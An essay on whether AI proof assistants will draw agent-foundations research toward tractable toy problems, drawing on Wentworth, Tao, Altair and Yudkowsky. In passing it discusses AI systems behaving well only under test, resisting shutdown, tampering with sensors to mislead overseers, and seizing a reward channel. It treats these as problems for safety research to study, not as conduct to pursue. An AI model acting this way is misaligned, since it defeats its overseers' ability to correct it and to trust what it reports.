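# Will AI provers pull agent foundations toward provable but irrelevant questions?

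## Agent foundations and AI provers: the background

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research in which researchers look for mathematical definitions and theorems about agents. An agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, such as a person, a chess program, or perhaps a company. Researchers ask what makes a physical process count as optimising something, how a reasoner much smaller than the world should form beliefs about it, and what it means to choose rationally when others can predict the choice. They want answers as exact as those of probability theory. They expect people to build machines that plan better than people do, and doubt that anyone can make such a machine safe without being able to state precisely what it is doing.

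Agent foundations grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and takes its name from a research agenda that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote there in the mid-2010s. Their argument for starting with theory was roughly that engineers normally make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it, but with a system far more capable than its makers, a single failure might be impossible to undo. Good behaviour under test is also weak evidence, because a system that can recognise a test has reason to behave well in it whatever its goals are. The designers therefore need to understand beforehand why their design will work. Soares and Fallenstein thought this understanding was missing even in principle, since designers with a computer of unlimited power still could not write a program that would reliably pursue a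 chosen goal in the physical world.

Soares drew a comparison with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by searching every continuation to the end of the game. No real machine can do this, but the description gave programmers something definite for their shortcuts to approximate. MIRI wanted the equivalent for a safe agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, made a related point in his 2018 dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. Its characters live in a world without Newtonian mechanics and study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. They don't plan to travel this way, but Yudkowsky's point is that people who can't solve this problem aren't ready to aim a rocket at the Moon.

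The work has since spread well beyond MIRI. GreaterWrong's *Agent Foundations*, an index of posts from the forum LessWrong, lists research on decision theory, measures of optimisation, learning in worlds too complex for the learner to describe, and natural latents, a proposal about shared concepts that led to a conjecture that AI proved in 2026. The title of an August 2025 post in the index, "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science", describes the field fairly.

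Most arguments about the value of agent foundations concern how much *trained systems* differ from *idealised agents*. A trained system is an AI whose behaviour comes from training a neural network, as with today's language models. An idealised agent is a mathematical object with properties no real system has, such as unlimited computing power or perfect optimisation.

The standard idealised agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. On each turn, it outputs an action, then receives an observation and a reward from an unknown environment. To choose an action, it considers every computer program that could be generating what it sees, discards those that conflict with its history so far, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much.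 AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights, assuming that it will also choose optimally at every later turn up to some horizon. The definition fits on one line, and people can prove theorems about it. But no computer could run AIXI, because working out which programs fit the history would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 no algorithm can do. A subtler defect is that every environment AIXI considers is computable but AIXI is not, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI, which makes it an awkward model of a machine that somebody could damage, copy or edit.

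To apply a theorem about AIXI to a language model, a researcher needs a further claim that connects the two, such as that training pushes networks toward AIXI's way of weighing hypotheses. Such a claim is a *bridging assumption*. It may well be true, but it isn't part of the theorem.

### From question to proof

Agent-foundations research usually begins with a *motivating question*, which asks in ordinary words about real AI systems, such as whether a capable system would let its operators switch it off. A researcher picks out an informal concept that the answer seems to depend on, replaces it with a definition, and uses the definition to write an exact claim, the *formal statement*. Then somebody tries to prove it. Getting from the question to the formal statement is called *formalisation*. This takes most of the judgement, and nearly every step leaves something out.

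Often the first formal statement is false or too hard to prove. The researcher then adds an assumption or narrows the setting until they can prove it. This produces a *provable variant* of the original question. Mathematicians do this all the time, and it is mostly good practice, but it goes wrong when the changes remove what mattered in the original question.

Newcomb's problem is small enough to show the whole chain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It is a *toy problem*, a small and fully specified situation that isolates one difficulty. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor that is right 99% of the time has predicted the player's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the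 opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. The contents of the boxes are fixed by the time the player chooses.

A player can choose by treating the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. A player who takes only the opaque box has a 99% chance of finding it full, compared with 1% for a player who takes both.

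- Opaque box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

By this calculation, the player should leave the $1,000 behind, even if the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. If *a* is the predictor's accuracy, taking one box has a higher expected payoff than taking both when 1,000,000*a* > 1,000,000(1 − *a*) + 1,000, that is, when *a* exceeds 0.5005.

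The causal argument favors taking both boxes. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and the player's choice can't change that. Let *p* be the probability that the box is full. Taking it alone is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would always advise taking both.

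Both arguments make perfectly good formal statements, and each has a proof of a line or two. They don't contradict each other, because they rest on different definitions of the expected value of an act: evidential decision theory uses the probability of the outcome given the act, and causal decision theory uses the probability that the act would bring the outcome about. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 over which definition a rational chooser should use. A proof of either statement leaves that disagreement exactly where it was. (The toy problem did accomplish something, all the same. Before it, many people took "maximise expected value" to be a single instruction.)

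Researchers in agent foundations took up Newcomb's problem because software is easy to predict, not because they expected anyone to offer an AI two boxes. A developer can run a model through thousands of staged situations before releasing it, and a competitor can run a copy. Two instances of one model may have to bargain, each able to predict that the other will reason much as it does. The researchers wanted to know how a trained system will reason in such a position, and that question is still open.

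A language model's behaviour comes from training on a large body of text, including half a century of essays defending both answers, and then from further training on tasks. No programmer wrote either decision rule into it. The model might take one box when a user poses the puzzle and follow the causal argument when it negotiates with its own copy, or it might have no consistent policy at all. Applying the evidential theorem requires assuming that the model chooses as if it were maximising value by the evidential definition, and only experiments on the model could support that assumption.

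### How an AI prover works

A *proof assistant* is software that checks proofs. The computer-checked results described below were checked with Lean. A user writes the definitions, the formal statement and the argument in Lean's language, which looks much like program code. Lean's kernel then verifies that the conclusion follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems by the rules of the logic. A shared library, mathlib, supplies definitions and proved lemmas so that users don't have to start from the axioms each time. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that acceptance establishes only that this exact formal statement follows in this exact setting. People have to judge whether the statement captures the intended problem.

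Work on Coq, one of the best-known proof assistants, began in 1984. Mathematicians were slow to adopt these tools because writing a proof in full formal detail took far longer than writing it on paper. Language models removed much of that labour, and then began to find proofs as well.

An *AI prover* is an AI system that finds proofs. When it works with Lean, the model proposes steps, Lean checks them, and the model revises those that fail or leave something unproved. For example, consider the claim above that one box beats two whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. Lean displays what the model may assume (*a* > 0.5005) and what it has to prove, the inequality between the two expected values. The model proposes a step, known as a tactic. If that tactic only simplifies the algebra, Lean reports that an inequality remains unproved. The model uses this report to choose another tactic,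 this time one for linear arithmetic, which proves the inequality, and the kernel accepts the result. A research theorem may need many thousands of such steps, with intermediate lemmas that the model has to invent, but the process is the same. A wrong guess uses a little computing time but can't make the final proof invalid, because the kernel accepts only valid proofs.

The kernel's check is also useful in training. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, compares it to the rules of Go, which let DeepMind's AlphaGo learn from games against itself because a computer could always determine who had won. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which together with a geometry system reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used Lean in the same way. When a problem was too hard, AlphaProof generated easier variants, proved those, and worked its way up to the original problem.

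Some AI provers write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose instead of using a proof assistant while they search. Human experts then referee the proofs, or a model translates them into Lean.

### Where provers stood in late 2026

First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, is a good independent measure of what AI provers can do. They collect problems that came up in mathematicians' own research and whose solutions have never appeared in print or online, so a model cannot simply recall the answer. For the round published in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) gave ten problems to four AI systems, allowed 24 hours and no human help, and had thirty specialists grade the anonymised answers. For seven of the ten problems, the editors judged at least one answer to be essentially flawless or to need only minor revisions. On a problem about a stochastic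 equation, one system took an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. No system made progress on a problem in metric geometry.

The costs were small. A single query to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $8 to $16 per problem. The more elaborate systems that academic teams had built around such models mostly cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, with a maximum of $951. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the provers did best on problems with the same structure as a result already in the literature.

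Four months later, on 14 October, First Proof (2026) reported the results of the next round. The best system solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888 in total, and a plain query to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

On 6 October, a month after its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems across mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the papers to an internal model. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of them came from one prompt to one agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average cost of a result very roughly between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on about one in eleven. It solved 63% of the 372 outright, and for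 another 27% it settled special cases, which are provable variants of the original problems.

Two of the October results are in theoretical computer science, which is closely related to agent foundations. Researchers in both fields study what a reasoner with limited time or memory can achieve, using definitions and proofs.

The better known of the two is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. In a unique game, each of many variables must be given a label from a fixed list, subject to constraints on pairs of variables. Under each constraint, the label of one variable determines the label of the other. If some labelling satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by guessing one label and following the consequences. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes much harder once a few constraints have to fail, and that with a long enough list of labels, it is NP-hard even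 to tell games in which nearly all the constraints can hold together from games in which hardly any can. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them.) In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that this mattered so much to his colleagues because it implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than one standard approximation technique is NP-hard too. OpenAI's proof comes with a Lean certificate.

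The other result is L = BPL. It concerns computers whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough for a handful of counters and pointers. If such a computer can solve a problem using random choices, with a small chance of error, it can also solve it without randomness.

Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked for many years toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture, read the new proof that night. She found that it used a strange recursive construction, unlike those specialists had been trying, and was so badly written that she needed an AI's help to follow it. She also imagined a mathematics that would be heavenly for people with vision and creativity, whose ideas AI could then check and carry out. Aaronson commented that everyone who cared about solving crisply stated problems was now in the same position.

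In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Three days after that news, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

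Riemann wrote down his hypothesis in 1859, and Khot's conjecture had been public for more than twenty years. Both were crisply stated and fully formalised long before any AI prover existed. Agent foundations has few conjectures that are already formalised, and its practitioners spend much of their effort trying to formalise the rest.

Tests of AI provers provide little evidence about that part of the work. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, describes its subject as the last and best-specified stage of research, when mathematicians already understand the question and the framework. Abouzaid and colleagues hold that finding the right definitions and conjectures is at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether an AI can do it. So the stage that AI has undoubtedly made easy is the last one. In *Mathematics in the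 Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls the change a shift from proof scarcity to proof abundance, and notes that journals, prizes and the idea of a research programme all took shape under scarcity.

### The dispute

The *streetlight effect* is the tendency to search where searching is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. When they find nothing, the policeman asks whether the man is sure he dropped them there. The man says he dropped them in the park, but the light is better here. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the story in 1964 as a warning to social scientists, and scientists in many fields now use the term.

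People who know agent foundations disagree about how AI provers will affect the field. Some expect researchers to drift toward toy problems and idealised agents, because a question about these may now take only an afternoon to answer, while a question about trained systems might need years of conceptual work before there is anything to prove. Others think a field with so few firm results should welcome more, even about agents that nobody could build. Some critics say agent foundations had become disconnected from trained systems well before provers were any good, so easier proofs make little difference to its real problem. Still others want to give AI systems as much of the theoretical work as possible, and early, provided that safeguards keep the work trustworthy. The disagreement is partly one of temperament, but much of it depends on factual questions, such as whether scientists change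 their questions when one kind of answer becomes easier to get, and whether anyone has ever learned something true about a trained agent from a theorem about an idealised one.

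## The case that provers will pull researchers toward the wrong questions

People who expect a drift toward toy problems need only assume that a researcher with two respectable projects will usually pick the one she can finish, which she may do without being lazy or dishonest.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a capable trained system would let its operators switch it off. An AI prover makes the proof much less work, but formalising the question and defending the assumption that connects the theorem to the real system still take roughly as much work as before. The total effort needed to answer her original question therefore hardly changes.

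Provers make results plentiful wherever exact statements already exist or are easy to write. In agent foundations, those statements are about toy problems and idealised agents. Newcomb's problem alone could lead to a long series of papers, because a researcher can vary the predictor's accuracy, let the player toss a coin, repeat the game, or replace the predictor with a copy of the player. A prover can start on any of these variants immediately. Researchers have no comparable stock of exact statements about trained systems.

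Career incentives also favor provable questions. Many young AI safety researchers live on grants of a few months and need something to show at the end. A theorem with a Lean certificate is close to ideal, since even a funder who can't follow the proof can be sure that it is valid. A researcher who spends six months failing to define a concept looks to outsiders as if they have done nothing. Funders can create this incentive just by finding theorems easier to judge, even if they don't think theorems matter most, and students will notice who gets hired.

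In the last and probably most harmful step, researchers start to choose definitions for the theorems they yield, because theorems have become easy to prove while good definitions are still hard to find. In the off-switch example, let *u* be the payoff that an agent expects if it keeps running, and *s* its payoff if somebody presses the button. If *u* is larger than *s*, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. A researcher could then define a safe agent as one that receives a bonus of *u* − *s* whenever somebody presses the button. The agent now expects *s* + (*u* − *s*) = *u* if they press it and *u* if they don't, so it gains nothing by interfering.

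That is a theorem, and a prover could extend it to unreliable buttons, several buttons, or agents that are still learning what *u* is. Another theorem could show that the agent gains nothing by keeping the button working. But a language model has no *u* or *s* to which an engineer could add a bonus. It might accept shutdown in one conversation and resist it in another because someone worded the request differently. A definition that covered this would be more useful but messy, and there might be nothing to prove about it for years. If most papers use the tidy definition, newcomers will learn it as the meaning of the phrase.

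Provers can also change the question more directly. A researcher who asks for a proof of a hard theorem may get a proof of an easier, related one, and then has to decide whether the easier result is enough. In October, for example, OpenAI's model settled only special cases of some problems.

All of this happened when people found the proofs themselves, but the time proofs took limited it. Researchers have a strong reason to ask whether a theorem would matter if true before they spend a year proving it, but hardly any reason to ask if the proof will take an afternoon.

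### Wentworth on streetlighting

The streetlight worry was familiar in AI safety before provers were very capable. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024), a theorist known for his work on natural abstractions, took it as given that most people in the field were working on problems because they were easy, rather than because humanity's survival plausibly depended on them. He tried to explain how this had happened.

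Wentworth began with selection, using two imagined researchers, Alice and Bob, who are new to the field and on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the sensors humans rely on give a false picture. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue with each other in front of a human judge. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob has some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he has produced something, but the effect of his work on humanity's survival is very hard to measure. If this happens across a field, most of the people left in it will be doing easy things. Wentworth noted that the easy things could still be the right ones,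 since selection favors them either way.

He told a similar story about companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI also needs a safety strategy, and consults two thinkers. One believes safety is incompatible with racing, but the other's view leaves some room for racing, and the company adopts a distorted version of that view. The story could extend to 2026, since a company with the best provers has a reason to favor a safety agenda in which progress consists of proofs.

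Wentworth doubted that selection explained everything, because he saw newcomers turn toward easy problems before any funder had judged them. His example is Carol, who also studies eliciting latent knowledge. She realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors so thoroughly that nobody could spot the failure, fix it, or train against it. She wonders whether the problem could be solved without trusting the sensors at all. Within seconds she finds she has no idea where to start, and she goes back to something easier.

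Carol justifies her work afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and declare the problem impossible without it, call the easier version useful progress, or hope that near-term AIs will solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thought, she doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He saw little point in arguing with her justifications, since she would always find another.

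He mostly criticized empirical work on existing kinds of AI, and saw theory as the exception. He singled out the people at ILIAD, a theory conference, who could see ways to approach the hard problems and so had less reason to avoid them, though he added that some people outside theory had made progress too. He wanted the field to recruit people with about as much technical skill as a physics postdoc, and to let them form a community largely separate from the existing one.

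The worry about provers applies Wentworth's argument to his own side. Alice left because she had nothing to show. With a prover, she could assume that the AI can tamper with at most *k* of 2*k* + 1 sensors, and prove that the majority reading is always correct because at least *k* + 1 sensors report the truth. She could then use the prover to study noisy sensors, sensors that fail together, and sensors that check one another. Alice would have results, as Bob did, and she would stay. But she would have assumed away the problem that stopped Carol, an AI that can fool all the sensors at once.

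In 2024, a theorist who was making progress on a hard problem had probably found something worthwhile, because progress was so difficult. A prover can give a theorist much the same sense of progress on almost any formal statement related to the problem. So the rule "work where you have traction" no longer offers much protection against pursuing the wrong questions.

### What his critics replied

The post drew a long and often irritated discussion. One critic, reviewing it later, argued that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, and that he had got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of the people in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The same critic had earlier defended Carol, arguing that adding an assumption and solving an easier version are standard ways to approach a hard problem and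 have worked well for engineers, provided that somebody eventually returns to the hard version. Where incentives do distort research, the remedy is to change them, since clever recruits respond to them too.

This critic also thought that theorists had wasted as much effort through stubbornness as others had through streetlighting. Theorists disagree about which problems are the core ones, so most of them must be wrong, and someone who never turns away from a hard problem may spend years on the wrong one. The critic's example was decision theory, which MIRI had favored partly because it was the easiest of the necessary problems to hire for. This is one person's understanding of the history, but if it is right, agent foundations researchers were already choosing problems partly for convenience a decade before AI provers.

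Leo Gao replied that most work in most fields is poor, often predictably so, but a few people do good work anyway. He pointed out that the great majority of papers at a leading machine-learning conference contribute nothing toward general AI, yet AI advances alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that the popularity of poor work bothered him more than the amount of it. Gao still wasn't persuaded, because in machine learning, too, many academics had disliked or ignored the early GPT papers that turned out to matter most.

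Another commenter raised a similar worry two years earlier, admitting to being half tempted, some days, to call all the theoretical work streetlighting. The commenter argued that toy models make claims about real AI look rigorous while leaving out the details that would show whether the models are right, whereas physicists can risk bold theories because they can find out by experiment when they are wrong. One of ILIAD's organisers was uneasy about Wentworth's praise, and expected that if theory did turn out to be useful, it would be through engaging with fairly mundane empirical work.

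None of this is strong evidence of how common streetlighting is. A commenter who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety thought that the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable things. Another thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem. Both were giving impressions, since nobody had done a count. The post's selection model is more persuasive than its flinching model because it requires only short grants and visible results. The flinching model depends on Wentworth's guesses about what goes on in other people's heads, and one reviewer dismissed it as armchair psychologizing.

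A commenter on Wentworth's side conceded that the field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems even by collectively streetlighting (working on problems because they are easy), but thought it would take far too long. If so, the objection to easy problems is mostly about time, and it is weaker for anyone who expects very capable AI to be decades away.

### When proofs stop standing in for understanding

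Pure mathematics has a similar problem. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao asked what mathematicians are trying to achieve. They want to solve problems, but also to develop theories and techniques, understand the world, train students, sustain a community and make things of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one of these goals came with progress on the others. Solving a hard problem usually took a new technique. Other researchers then took up the technique, students learned it, somebody wrote the textbook, and people found applications elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore measure progress by the problems they solved and expect progress on the other goals to follow.

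Tao expects AI to break this link through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Generative models are built to produce output that looks satisfactory, which makes them unusually good at meeting a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The AI industry also has a financial interest in achievements it can demonstrate and quote, such as the number of famous problems solved.

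To show what the score leaves out, Tao started from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and kept repairing it. He ended with five stages:

1. Somebody generates a proof.
2. Somebody verifies it. Without this stage the literature would fill with wrong proofs, and mathematicians with public email addresses already receive plenty of those.
3. Somebody explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand.
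4. The community digests the result, accepts it and uses it.
5. The result enters the settled theory of the field, in its natural generality and with the right proof instead of the first one.

Provers and proof assistants speed up the first two stages far more than the later ones, so results pile up after the second stage. The public database of Erdős problems already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, and no expert has vouched for the proofs in many of them. Some submitters say they aren't qualified to do so themselves. AI can help with explanation, but Tao warns that a proof can be too smoothly written. Human authors tend to leave signs of struggle at the difficult steps, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. He considers the fifth stage the slowest, the hardest to automate and the most valuable.

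Tao's remedy is to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and absorbing results. He also suggests that nobody should publish a result, even a computer-checked one, unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He made all this conditional on AI becoming able to do a reasonable share of research mathematics at a reasonable cost. The proofs of October and November met that condition.

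Agent foundations looks more exposed to this pull than mathematics in one respect, because its researchers mostly write their own formal statements and so set the standard their work is judged by. Tao's pipeline begins with an open problem, and the wording of famous problems is fixed. Nobody can weaken the Riemann Hypothesis, prove the weaker statement and get credit for the original. Agent foundations needs two more stages. Before Tao's first stage, somebody has to ask whether the statement captures the motivating question, and after his last, somebody has to test the bridging assumption on a trained system. A prover doesn't speed up either of these very much.

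Someone who spent a year proving theorems about an idealised agent usually also learned where the definition worked and where it was awkward, and that knowledge may have been more valuable than the theorems. With an AI prover, a researcher could get the same theorems without spending that year or learning as much about the definition.

However, agent foundations researchers have never judged work by its theorems as strictly as mathematicians have. Much of their output consists of informal posts, and some have built reputations on a good question or a new concept. Goodhart's law depends on people caring about a measure, and people in this field care less about proving theorems. Tao's account is also mainly a forecast. He has early signs of a backlog, but no measurement showing that the goals of mathematics have already diverged.

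### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. A researcher can work on a provable variant of the motivating question, where each attempt takes 400 hours and has a 50% chance of success, or on the motivating question itself, where she gets one result per 1,000 hours. Then a prover cuts the 400 hours to 40 and changes nothing else.

| | Without a prover | With a prover |
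|---|---|---|
| Hours per attempt on the variant | 400 | 40 |
| Hours per result on the variant | 800 | 80 |
| Variant results per 1,000 hours | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Results on the motivating question per 1,000 hours | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance at which the variant breaks even | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Relevance, *r*, is the value of a variant result as a fraction of the value of a result on the motivating question. Without the prover, 1,000 hours on the variant are worth 1.25*r*, so the variant breaks even when *r* is 0.8. With the prover, they are worth 12.5*r*, and the break-even point drops to 0.08. In general, the break-even point is *h*/(*pH*), where *h* is the hours per attempt, *p* is the chance of success and *H* is the hours per result on the motivating question, so it falls in proportion to the hours per attempt.

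Suppose first that a variant result is worth very little, say 0.02 of a result on the motivating question. A researcher who spends 1,000 hours on the variant produces 12.5 × 0.02 = 0.25, a quarter of the value she could have produced on the motivating question. She would therefore avoid the variant if she judged results by their value. But a funder who counts results gives her a reason to choose it, because she can report 12.5 results instead of one, and three quarters of the value of her time is then lost. Before the prover, she could have reported only 1.25 variant results instead of one, so a funder's count gave her little reason to switch.

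Now suppose that a result on the variant is worth 0.3. Before the prover, 1,000 hours on the variant produced results worth 0.375, and she was right to avoid it. Now the same hours produce results worth 3.75. She should switch, and anyone who accused her of streetlighting would be wrong. The variant is no more relevant than before, but it is now nearly four times as good a use of her time as the original question. The same arithmetic can therefore support either the worry about provers or the defence of switching, depending on whether researchers count results or weigh them by relevance. Which they do is a factual matter, and some researchers have begun to measure how AI tools change the topics that scientists choose.

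In the calculation so far, the twelfth variant is worth as much as the first, which is rarely true. Suppose the first is worth 0.3 and each later one half as much as the one before, so the second is worth 0.15 and the third 0.075. However many variants a researcher proves, their total value stays below 0.6. If she spends all 1,000 hours on them, she therefore does worse than if she had spent all her time on the motivating question, even though her first result was far above the break-even point. Her best plan is to prove two variants, which takes 160 hours and yields 0.45, and spend the other 840 hours on the motivating question, for a total of 1.29. A third variant would yield only 0.075, while the same 80 hours on the motivating question would yield 0.08.

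With diminishing returns, the prover makes a researcher who knows when to stop 29% more productive and one who doesn't about 40% less productive, even though the second researcher has far more publications.

A prover would also help somewhat with the motivating question. If proofs took 300 of the 1,000 hours needed for a result and the prover cut them to 30, the other 700 hours of conceptual work would remain. A result would then take 730 hours, and the break-even relevance would rise from 0.08 to about 0.11.

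*r* is the most uncertain of these numbers, because nobody knows how to measure it. A reviewer who liked Wentworth's post still doubted that researchers should always work backwards from a given problem, since people with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity. On that view, a low estimate of relevance made in advance may be weak evidence that the work will turn out to be irrelevant.

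But errors in the other direction are easy to make and now do more harm. When the threshold was 0.8, a researcher had to believe that her variant was nearly as good as the real question, and a colleague could challenge her on it. At 0.08, she only has to believe that it helps a little. If she puts *r* at 0.1 and it is really 0.03, she will switch in good faith and produce 0.375 when she could have produced 1. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post had often told researchers that their approach was nowhere near sufficient. They seldom claimed it would solve the problem, and usually answered that it was still a useful part of some larger solution. With a prover, that answer justifies choosing a project if it is true, but neither the researcher nor her funder has a reliable way to check.

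## The case that firm results about idealised agents are worth having

Defenders of agent foundations mostly agree that nobody will ever build the agents they study. But they think people are confused about agents in general, and that confusion is easier to find and remove in a simple imaginary case than in a complicated real one. On this view, a theorem can be useful even if it never becomes part of a larger solution.

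Alex Altair, who runs a fellowship for agent foundations researchers, described his work in an August 2025 post on GreaterWrong. He wants to understand a real phenomenon, but he works almost entirely with mathematics because he thinks that what makes something an agent doesn't depend on what it is made of. He thinks this is different from both science, which looks for theories to explain observations, and mathematics, which derives theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. He admits that researchers still don't know which mathematical objects are the right ones.

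People often ask Altair what experiments he plans to run, and he finds the question awkward. The powerful agents he worries about don't exist yet, and he thinks building one to learn from it would be far too dangerous. He also doesn't think current models show the phenomenon he wants to study. More fundamentally, he thinks researchers lack understanding rather than data. Chemists needed a huge number of observations because the laws of matter could have been different in countless ways. With AI, people already know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. They want to know what follows from those laws, such as how many AI systems would seek resources and self-preservation whatever their final goals were.

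Altair's precedent is computability theory. Turing worked out in 1936 what a computer could and couldn't do, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one, and as far as Altair can tell he didn't need experiments to do it. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have managed this, because nothing he had encountered would have suggested the idea of a computing machine, but thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have, without first inventing the transistor. Researchers have also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing ahead of the machines.

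Altair also describes Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. This is doubtful, because Turing wrote the paper to settle a question in logic, whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement. The doubt matters little to the argument, which depends only on the theory having come first and been useful later. Critics raised a more serious worry under the post, that computation may be unusually easy to formalise.

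If Altair is right that the answers are already implicit in what people know, then AI provers would be very useful, because they are good at deduction. But a prover can only start deducing once somebody has chosen the mathematical objects, and Altair says that choice is unsettled.

### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

Yudkowsky defends unbounded analysis as a method. *Unbounded analysis* defines the term as working out what a program would do even if running it would take an impossibly large computer. He argues that anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with less, so researchers who fail at the unlimited version must be confused about what the problem involves. MIRI's comparison with Shannon's chess program comes from this reasoning.

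In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He correctly concluded that there was a man inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic, as in Babbage's calculating engine, because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position and the opponent may do anything. Poe was right about what makes chess hard for a computer, but wrong that no machine could play it.

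Shannon's program shows why. A game is drawn if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so every game ends and the tree of possible games is finite. A finished game is worth 1 if the program has won, 0 if it has drawn and −1 if it has lost. Earlier positions get their values from the positions that can follow them. On the program's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position the program can move to, and on the opponent's turn, as much as the worst position the opponent can move to. The program then plays the move that leads to the position with the highest value. No move has to follow necessarily from the position, because the program can compare them all.

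No computer could finish this calculation, so Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* goes on to describe a program that stops after a few moves and estimates the value of the positions it has reached. The estimate is mostly a count of material, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. A king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. The program then works backwards through the estimates just as the ideal one works backwards through the true values. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but throughout that time programmers knew they were estimating the true values that the ideal program would calculate.

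Suppose a philosopher holds that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and writes ideal goodness as a Greek letter. The paper would look very formal, but somebody trying to turn it into code would have nothing to put in the function that computes a move's goodness. Yudkowsky wants researchers to ask whether they could write the program if the computer were big enough, because asking this exposes the gap without running any code.

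AIXI passes that test, which is a large part of why Yudkowsky considers it a turning point for alignment theory. When somebody pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. With a vaguer proposal, the argument might have gone on for years.

*Unbounded analysis* describes how the method goes wrong. In one of its cases, an AI designs its own successor and wants the successor to keep its goals. A researcher could make the proof easy by assuming that the AI simulates the successor exactly and checks everything it will do. But the AI would then have to be larger than its successor, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last. The assumption also removes the hard part of the problem, which is how to trust a successor whose actions you can't predict. Yudkowsky's main warning sign is a paper that was too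 easy to write. He advises researchers to state exactly what the simplification removed, add it as a requirement, and try again.

### What a theorem can buy

Wentworth came to similar conclusions from Goodhart's law. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) he argued that a rough definition of what people want may be fine until something powerful optimises for it. So he looks for definitions that hold up however hard something optimises for them, and calls them True Names.

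His example is an engineer who wants to be sure that a device's stray radio emissions don't give away its internal signals. She designs it so that the emissions have zero correlation with the signals, but an adversary with cleverer statistics reads the signals anyway. For instance, suppose the signal *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is *Y* = *X*². The covariance is E[*XY*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*] = E[*X*³] − 0 = 0, so the correlation is zero. But whenever the leak is 0, the adversary knows that the signal is 0. The leak carries about 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits.

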